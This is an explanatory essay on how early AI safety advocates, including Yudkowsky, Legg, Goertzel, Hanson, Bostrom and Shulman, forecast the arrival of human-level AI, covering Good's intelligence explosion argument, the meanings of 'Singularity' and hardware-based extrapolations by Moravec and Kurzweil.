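# Early AI safety advocates' expectations of human-level AI within a century

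## Who expected human-level AI this century, and what did they mean by it?

Human-level AI means a machine that matches people across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. In 2010 few computer scientists were trying to build one, but a small group of philosophers, programmers and writers thought somebody could well succeed before 2100, and that people should start preparing decades ahead. Most of the group had ties to the Singularity Institute in California (since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, or to scattered researchers who wanted to build "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), software that could learn and reason about any subject.

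Early AI safety advocates were less sure about human-level AI than their reputation suggests. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the Singularity Institute's position, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so they could not be very confident that it would arrive in the next few decades. They could not rule it out either, and because so much was at stake, they wanted safety planning to allow for it. It is easier to argue that human-level AI will arrive within a century than within a few decades.

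### Good's argument

The circle took its sense of urgency from an older idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Irving John Good was a statistician, and the argument that made the paper famous is short:

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
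2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than people do.
3. Its products are better designers still, and they produce successors of their own.
4. Machine intelligence therefore climbs rapidly, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

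In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the step on which the argument depends. If a machine is more intelligent than people, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers split the argument into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than any human will follow, and superintelligence will follow that. By superintelligence he meant a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To be conservative, he allowed centuries for the first development and decades for each of the others.

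Faster computers could strengthen the effect. Suppose designers double computer speed every two years, and human-level AIs then take over the design work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after it six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers credited this "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and pointed out that physical limits must stop it somewhere. The speed explosion is logically independent of Good's argument, because machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse.

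Good's reasoning has gaps. It assumes that intelligence can be compared between very different systems. It also assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible with reasonable effort, but Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the easiest improvements come first, so returns may diminish. They still expected rapid progress, partly because there might by then be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the new software. Neither gap affects the date of the first machine, because the argument starts only once somebody has built it. As Chalmers noted, the premise that such machines are coming needs separate support.

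### "The Singularity"

The word "Singularity", which brought these ideas to the public, came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge's list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, traces it to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA laboratory that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. By the Singularity, he meant the point beyond which human models of the future stop working, because something more intelligent than humans is driving events. He listed AI as one of several ways to reach it, along with computer networks that "wake up", intimate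 links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "Singularity" to its largest audience and gave it a date. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) described a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly, ending in a merger of people with their machines. In a Q&A accompanying the book, Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045. He expected machines that matched the range and subtlety of human intelligence well before then, and called them "just the precursor". The distinction was easy to lose, and by 2006 the later date had appeared in a Los Angeles Times headline, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*.

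Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's leading theorist, found the resulting confusion annoying and tried to clear it up on the MIRI blog (2007). He distinguished Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's unpredictable future, and Good's intelligence explosion, which was the version he himself defended. These views support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anybody who extends today's curve of computing power smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both Vinge, who thought such a future unforeseeable, and Good, who expected such machines to speed progress beyond the old curve. Yudkowsky's distinctions did not help much. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes a 2008 conversation that went badly because the interviewer had taken him for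 a disciple of Kurzweil.

The confusion matters when judging the forecasts. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem requiring new insight, so the success or failure of Kurzweil's curves would not show whether the institute was right.

### The people and their organisations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its purpose was then to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant reliably benevolent. It later became the organisation best known for warning about such machines. By 2010 it had turned to theory, essays and an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were among those who wrote its papers. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive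 director by November. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said the change was meant to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a separate organisation that had just acquired the Summit, and added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, in 2005. For some years it had only three salaried researchers besides him. Anders Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the institute at first mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg worked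 with Bostrom on whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain's structure into software that reproduces its function. Stuart Armstrong joined in 2011 to work on AI safety. The institute closed in April 2024 (404 Media, *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, 2024), after the university's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising.

Other members of the circle wanted to build general AI themselves. Ben Goertzel ran a company, Novamente, to build it and started the AGI conference series (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, introduction). Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and two years later co-founded DeepMind, a London company whose stated aim was general AI.

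These people knew one another well. The Singularity Institute helped fund the start of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and Goertzel for a time held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, presented at the Oxford institute's first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, and the AGI conference came to Oxford the following year. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI, is a book-length argument about the intelligence explosion between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who was a research associate at Oxford. Because these people read and discussed so much of the same material, their agreement about dates is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

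In a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anybody who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out the human race. He agreed that the risks were real but had found no careful argument that disaster was likely. He thought the way to learn how to make AGI safe was to build simple systems and study them.

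### Three separate claims

Goertzel's position shows why it helps to separate the circle's beliefs into three claims: that people will build human-level AI within some stated period, that vastly superhuman AI will follow soon after, and that the outcome will be catastrophic unless somebody takes great care beforehand. Goertzel was working to build human-level AI. He considered a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI possible, but very unlikely until a machine had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human, and he rejected the strong claim about danger. Somebody else could just as consistently believe that human-level AI is two centuries away and will be lethal when it comes.

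This section is about whether and when human-level AI will arrive. The evidence comes from computing, neuroscience and the record of AI research, and very little of it bears on whether a superhuman machine would be friendly.

### What would count, and how to put a date on it

The Singularity Institute's fullest explanation of what it meant by human-level AI came from Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*. They meant systems that match or exceed human intelligence "in virtually all domains of interest". This excluded Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. Watson could answer trivia questions faster than any human player, but they wrote that it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science, even with a month's warning. It was narrow AI, a system that performs well only on a limited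 set of problems. They wanted to reserve the term AI for a machine that could invent new technologies, acquire social skills and find its way in unfamiliar surroundings as its goals required.

The word "virtually" makes that definition imprecise. A program that outperforms every living mathematician but cannot run a kitchen falls short of it, and people can disagree about how many such failures it allows. Other authors set different thresholds. Chalmers asked only for the intelligence of an average human and judged it purely by behaviour, leaving aside whether the machine would be conscious. Vinge's date was for something greater than human intelligence, and Good's was for a machine far beyond it. Their dates are therefore forecasts of different events.

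A single year doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is, so people who collected forecasts often asked for the three years by which the respondent saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. Someone who answers 2030, 2060 and 2150 thinks there is one chance in ten that human-level AI will exist by 2030, an even chance that it will exist by 2060, and one chance in ten that it still won't exist in 2150. The 120-year gap between the first and last years shows how unsure this forecaster is. Such estimates usually assume that no catastrophe halts science. Chalmers attached a similar condition to the premises of his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters", which covered both disasters and a deliberate decision to stop.

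### AI around 2010

When such estimates were made in 2010, AI programs were useful but limited, and no working system was general in even a modest way. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kurzweil could list software that read electrocardiograms, landed aircraft, routed telephone calls and invested other people's money, but each system was confined to its own task. Researchers also remembered earlier disappointments. The field's founders had badly underestimated its difficulty when they planned their 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and a commercial boom in the 1980s had ended in a collapse of interest known as an "AI winter". Few researchers worked on general intelligence, though they had their own small conference. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as progressing very fast. Even Chalmers, who put the chance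 of human-level AI before 2100 somewhere above one half, thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Yudkowsky and colleagues could nevertheless point to advantages that the Dartmouth generation had lacked, including better learning methods, rising research budgets, faster hardware, new findings about the brain and enormous collections of data.

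## What dates and probabilities did they give?

Around 2010, the advocates' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive ranged from the 2020s to about 2100. They usually gave these dates in emails, blog posts, comments and interviews rather than papers, with conditions that are easily lost when someone quotes only the year.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the earliest dates, when he was in his late teens and early twenties. In a 1996 essay, he calculated that the Singularity would come in 2021. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue of published forecasts, he extended the trend in computer hardware and added a simple model of machines that improve their own hardware. In a September 1999 email headed *Re: Singularity?*, he wrote that he expected other AI researchers to need until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he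 would like to have it done by 2005.

Yudkowsky's 2005 date was a goal. On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a proposal for an open-source AI project with a target date of 2010, assuming that work began soon. In *The Plan to Singularity* itself, he wrote that 2005 would be preferable, and that the target was the probable deadline for having AI ready before more destructive technologies arrived, not the most likely date. His main concern was nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, which he expected by 2010 at the latest and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse. In 2001 he wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur. He had a target of 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it with $100 million a year in funding.

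Yudkowsky made forecasts as well as setting targets. In 2001 he wrote that the Singularity Institute's "final-stage AI", the finished version of the self-improving program it hoped to build, would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding.

His emails from that year sound more certain. In January a correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky's date had once been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, did not dispute this. He said his date had moved mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a group of ordinary computers wired together to act as one. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that because brain cells fire only about 200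 times a second, the brain needs huge numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip can do in sequence. Nanotechnology, cognitive science and commercial AI had all moved faster than he expected. Finally, he had begun to ask when he would need to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity. A careful planner prepares for an early date without thinking it the most likely one, so some of the shift may reflect this new question rather than a change in when he expected the Singularity to happen.

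In October, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Re: Posthuman Politics* that he put 90% probability on the Singularity arriving between 2005 and 2020, and that he would extend the range to 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it. He considered a Singularity as late as 2050 "beyond the fringes of probability" and not worth planning for, barring a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology.

He later explained that he had arrived at 2005 to 2020 by starting with his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until an earlier or later date no longer seemed very likely. Psychologists have found that people who build a range this way tend to stop too soon, because they stay close to their starting guess.

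Yudkowsky has since disowned all of this, asking readers of his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. People still argue about how much the early dates should count against him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his record which admits to choosing unfavourable examples, treats the 2001 forecast as a clear miss and a sign that he overrated his own insights. It also cites a 2005 essay, too late for the disavowal to cover, in which he still seemed to think that a very small team at the institute could build general AI using his theory. His defenders answered that he had been barely an adult, had labelled the forecast a guess and had visibly learned from it. Yudkowsky later said in his defence that almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on such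 things, but by October 2001 he was giving a 90% probability to a fifteen-year range, which was far too narrow.

### From years to decades

By 2009 Yudkowsky's range was much wider, and 2050, which he had called absurd eight years earlier, was well within it. In a recorded conversation that year with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, he said it seemed obvious that people would build an AI able to improve itself all the way to superintelligence in the "not-too-distant future". Aaronson asked whether this meant decades. Yudkowsky answered, "One to ten decades, sure", and added, "Probably on the lower side of that", according to MIRI's transcript, *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*. That gives a range of 2019 to 2109, with the earlier half more likely.

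Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. Yudkowsky called the timing of AI "very much a battle of the priors", meaning that the answer depends mostly on people's starting assumptions, and said that much of what people know about it is hard to put into words. He did not claim to have conclusive evidence, and he gave no probability for any part of his range.

He later stopped naming years. In a 2021 essay he called naming them "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared that the numbers would be stupider than the intuitions and that he would then rely on the numbers. After 2001 he had reason to worry about this. One critic objected that he was dismissing forecasting altogether. His policy also has a drawback, because nobody can check his intuitions about timing if he doesn't give dates.

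### Legg and Goertzel

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual review of predictions, Shane Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to estimate the date more systematically, his most likely year was still 2025, but the average of his distribution was 2028 because of the probability he gave to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when human-level AGI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

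Legg thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, leaving the problem of finding the right algorithms. He was then learning neuroscience, and the way the brain learns from reward seemed to him a sensible design for an AGI. He considered the cortex the hard part and doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to help, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill its role.

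Carl Shulman, one of the Singularity Institute's writers, challenged Legg in the comments below the post. He argued that other people as clever and well informed as Legg did not cluster around the same dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI and thought about the growth of computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he granted that this was quite likely a selection bias. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with strong credentials in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, and added that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much in building AGI. Legg may have had good reasons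 for this view, but by his own account he knew the field only slightly, and he did not explain why Tenenbaum disagreed.

Legg gave two slightly different forecasts in 2011. Alexander Kruel, who was emailing the same questions to several dozen researchers, asked him for the years by which he gave human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On 31 December he wrote on his blog that he still predicted a log-normal distribution (one with a long tail of later dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, provided nothing "crazy" such as a nuclear war happened.

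Legg gave 2028 as the year by which he saw an even chance in the interview, and as the mean of his distribution on the blog. The two forecasts differ more in their late tails. Measured from the end of 2011, the blog distribution peaks at 13 years and has a mean of 16. A log-normal curve with those values reaches 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2036, whereas the 90% date he gave Kruel was 2050. His 2009 window was just as narrow. If he thought the chances of an earlier and a later arrival were equal, he was 95% sure of human-level AGI by 2036. He was therefore less confident in the interview than on the blog, although the middle of his forecast hardly changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a recent interview in which he again gave an even chance by 2028, this time for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks most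 people typically perform.

Ben Goertzel's forecast was shorter still. Around 2010 he wrote on Less Wrong, a discussion site that much of the circle used, that it was "reasonably likely", though not certain, that human-level AGI could be created with his own OpenCogPrime design in something like three to ten years. He added that, as far as he could recall, he had always made such projections on the condition of adequate funding, which the project did not yet have.

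The shortest forecasts in the circle came from people who were building AI or planned to. Yudkowsky was predicting in 2001 that his own team would succeed, Goertzel was predicting that his own design would work, and Legg co-founded DeepMind within a year of his 2009 post. People who work on a problem may know things about it that outsiders don't, but they are also the most likely to underestimate how long their own project will take and to have entered the field because they thought success was near.

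### Hanson and Bostrom

Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom had no AI projects of their own, and both gave longer and less precise estimates. In *Setting The Stage*, Hanson (2008) opened his debate with Yudkowsky by listing what he thought they agreed on. The list included the claim that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, even though the rate of progress so far did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. The wording is Hanson's, but it is consistent with what Yudkowsky told Aaronson the following year.

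Yudkowsky and Hanson differed on how human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought programmers would probably get there first by writing AI directly. Hanson took the apparent rate of progress and the opinion of most older AI researchers at face value, and concluded that this approach was many decades from success. Trend projections suggested to him that whole brain emulation would take about two to six decades, arriving between 2028 and 2068, so he guessed that emulation would come first. Two people could therefore agree on "within a century" for different reasons, and evidence that one technology would take longer might not change the forecast for the other.

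Bostrom became more cautious over time. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), he argued that it was plausible to expect superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. According to AI Impacts, he clarified in 2008 that he gave this no better than even odds. Even in 1997, he warned that the trend in computer chips probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, and that anyone forecasting further ahead would have to accept a wider range of dates. In 2000 he argued, without giving definite odds, that people should take seriously the prospect of human-level AI before 2050.

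People sometimes left out this caution when they repeated the forecasts. One list of Singularity predictions gave Bostrom's date as 2004. A Less Wrong commenter who knew him objected that he spread his probability broadly over the twenty-first century and left much of it for later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but he also thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100.

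### A median near 2100

Shulman, who was at the institute, gave the latest date. In 2013 he was arguing on Less Wrong with someone who had cited Kurzweil's date of 2045, and a reader asked for his own. He put his median near the end of the century, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress first. He counted human-level AI as reached once it was technically feasible to build a machine able to do "most anything a human can do". He called the estimate neither very stable nor solid, and said he would change it a good deal if he saw the views of people with strong forecasting records who had studied the question.

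Yudkowsky, who had written the institute's 2010 paper with Shulman, was astonished. He wrote that Shulman was the first "halfway-sane person" he had ever heard put the median at 2100. If Yudkowsky believed it himself, he said, he would be relieved and would put almost all his current time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. He would also worry more about engineered diseases and climate change. He might still work on AI safety, but he would be writing mostly for his successors.

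Shulman argued mainly from the rate of progress. AI research had been going for sixty years or more with rapidly improving hardware, and that improvement would probably slow dramatically during the century. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation did not seem to be coming much faster. If those trends continued, machines would need decades to match people even at many tasks that required far less than general intelligence. Useful inventions such as solar panels and electric cars had also taken decades to compete with their rivals. Among researchers, he thought, the view that AGI would come before mid-century was held mainly by groups selected for their enthusiasm about it.

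Yudkowsky asked what else he would have to believe if he learned that AGI had arrived only in 2120, with no great catastrophe before then. Computer chips would have nearly stopped improving by about 2033, and academic AI would have stagnated. The machine learning methods that financial firms were advancing would have levelled off, stayed secret or never become general. Nanotechnology would have disappointed its supporters, regulators would have held back biotechnology permanently, and Anders Sandberg would have been wrong about basically everything to do with brain emulation.

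Shulman did not find these things so hard to believe. Chip features would shrink to the size of atoms at about the time Yudkowsky named, so a slowdown then would not be very surprising. Nanotechnology's supporters had always been too optimistic. Biotechnology might produce cleverer scientists, but even on a fast schedule the methods would take ten to twenty years to develop and ten more to come into wide use, and the children would need another twenty to grow up. Most of the benefit would come in the last quarter of the century. Sandberg's simulation of when brain emulation would arrive gave a wide range of dates centred on about 2075, and Sandberg separately doubted whether neuroscientists would understand the brain well enough.

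The last of these points is the most damaging to Yudkowsky's case, because he had cited Sandberg as a reason to expect an earlier date. The rest depends on how far AI had already come. Shulman asked how much of the remaining distance to AGI researchers had covered between 1992 and 2002, and between 2002 and 2012. Someone who thinks they covered little of it in each decade will expect a long wait unless progress speeds up, and Yudkowsky was counting on at least one of several technologies to speed it up.

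Another participant was puzzled that the institute's researchers had not already agreed on a shared forecast, since the question was so central to their work. Yudkowsky had thought they more or less had. When he asked Shulman in person for his actual median, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083. Even that fell outside the range Yudkowsky had thought they all shared, so colleagues who wrote papers together had evidently held very different expectations for years without noticing.

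### What the institute put its name to

The institute had once made a bolder prediction. The blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduces an introduction in which the institute said humanity would become capable of creating smarter-than-human intelligence "Sometime in the next few years or decades". It considered AI only one of the possible ways to do this.

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues dropped the earlier confidence and took a cautious position without giving a probability, so Shulman and Yudkowsky could both put their names to it. A definite median would have exposed a disagreement between the two that they didn't discover until 2013.

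Luke Muehlhauser was similarly careful. Writing as lukeprog (2011), he began *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* with the sentence "Humans may create human-level artificial intelligence in this century." A reader complained that it said very little. In a 2012 paper, he and Anna Salamon went somewhat further, claiming a significant probability that human-level AI would arrive this century, without saying how large.

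In MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, Muehlhauser (2013) wrote that anyone at least 70% sure that AI would come in the next 30 years, or that it would take more than 100, was "pretending to know too much". By that standard, a reasonable person would give AI less than a 70% chance of arriving by 2043 and more than a 30% chance of arriving by 2113.

The table lists the forecasts in the order in which people made them.

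| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Yudkowsky | Singularity in 2021 | Hardware trend continues |
| 1997 | Bostrom | Superintelligence plausible by about 2033; in 2008, probability no more than half | None recorded |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | AI by 2020 if left to others | Current rate of progress |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky | AI project finished by 2010, preferably 2005 | A target; work starts soon |
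| 2000 | Bostrom | Human-level AI before 2050 worth taking seriously | None recorded |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Institute's own AI surpasses humans in 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Depends on funding |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | 90% chance that the Singularity falls in 2005–2020 | No nuclear war or revolt against technology |
| 2008 | Hanson | Machine intelligence more likely than not within a century; emulation in two to six decades | Trends continue |
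| 2009 | Yudkowsky | Self-improving AI in one to ten decades, probably at the lower end | None stated |
| 2009 | Legg | Roughly human-level AGI: likeliest year 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 | None stated |
| c. 2010 | Goertzel | Human-level AGI reasonably likely in three to ten years | His own design, adequately funded |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Little confidence in the next few decades, but no ruling it out | None stated |
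| 2011 | Legg, interview | Human-level AI: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | No global catastrophe |
| 2011 | Legg, blog | Human-level AGI: likeliest year 2025, mean 2028 | No nuclear war or similar |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Significant probability of human-level AI this century | None recorded |
| 2013 | Muehlhauser | Less than 70% by 2043; more than 30% by 2113 | None stated |
| 2013 | Shulman | Median for human-level AI near 2100, later given as 2083 | No catastrophe halts progress |
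| 2014 | Bostrom | Fairly sizeable chance by mid-century; more than 10% that it takes until after 2075 or even 2100 | Science continues without major disruption |

In 2013 Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that anyone who broke either of his limits was pretending to know too much. Comparing other forecasts with those limits shows how far apart the institute and some of its friends had moved. Shulman's median satisfies both. Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years breaks the second. Legg, one of the founders of DeepMind, breaks the first, even in the more cautious forecast he gave Kruel, which put the chance at 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

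## Could the date be read off the growth of computing power?

Several of the early dates, among them Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a Singularity in 2021, came from projecting the growth of computer hardware. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a brain performs per second.
2. Plot how many operations per second a fixed sum of money has bought in the past, and extend the line into the future.
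3. Find the year in which the line reaches the estimate for the brain.

People who used this method usually invoked Moore's law, originally an observation about the number of components on a chip and later a loose name for the steady fall in the price of computing. That trend was more regular than almost anything else in AI. But neuroscientists had not settled the number in step 1, and step 3 only gives the year when computers become powerful enough, which may not be when a machine can think.

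### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the first step for decades. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take one billion instructions per second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions per second.

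Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth over a third or a three-hundredth.

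The estimate had also changed over the years. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10¹² per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Anders Sandberg, replying to the 1998 paper, started from the connections between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁶. He also suggested that counting neurons would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times larger, but his numbers make it smaller by that factor.

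The predicted date depends on how much the computer can cost, as well as on how much computing power the brain is thought to have. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. By 1998 he had settled on the $1,000 machine, whose hardware he expected to match the brain in the 2020s. He saw no reason to tie up a $20 million computer imitating one person when millions of people were available.

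The supercomputer came early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million to make a machine that performed more than 10¹³ operations per second. Yudkowsky later treated 2010 as Moravec's date for AI itself, and readers objected that the book gave that date only for hardware. Moravec's later article *Rise of the Robots* put the dates for hardware and AI further apart, with robot brains starting to rival human intelligence in 2050.

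### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what each region of the brain does and 10¹⁹ for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. He based his dates on the lower figure.

He also thought that progress in hardware was speeding up. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted this formula to the record:

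log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4ᵗ − 11

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and t is the number of centuries since 1900. In 2023, t is 1.23 and 3.4ᵗ is about 4.5, so the right-hand side comes to 16. A thousand dollars therefore buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the equivalent of one human brain.

Kurzweil thought hardware alone would not be enough. He expected the software to come from research on the brain, and both to be ready by the end of the 2020s. On that basis, he bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge, in conversation, that it is human.

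AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers would therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching the whole human race, counted as ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each.

Kurzweil did not count this as the Singularity, because he thought the expansion of intelligence was not yet profound enough. He placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected a year's new hardware to be a billion times as powerful as all the human brains of his day. AI Impacts found no reason for choosing a billion, or for thinking that the events of the early 2030s would not transform society. A lower threshold would have brought his date forward by up to about a decade. His exact year is also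 slightly early by his own formula, under which $1,000 would not buy the 10²⁶ calculations per second he needed until about 2049.

### How much does a mistake about the brain matter?

Suppose that $1,000 bought a billion operations per second in 2005, and that the number of operations per second it buys doubles every 18 months. The year when $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain then depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, as follows.

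| Operations per second in a brain | Doublings needed | Crossing year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 13.3 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁶ | 23.3 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | 33.2 | 2055 |

Each row is a thousand times the one above it, which is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or 15 years of growth. Underestimating the brain's computing power a thousandfold therefore makes the predicted date only 15 years too early. Under Kurzweil's formula, in which the doublings keep getting shorter, the error is between eight and nine years.

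This made the method attractive to people who wanted to know whether AI could arrive within a century. In August 1992 Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, even that gap would close in 50 years, around 2042.

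Vinge gave a narrower range, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave fixed years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the past thirty years. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift the date by 15 years, and Vinge's range spanned only 25, so he needed to be fairly sure of that estimate as well as the growth trend.

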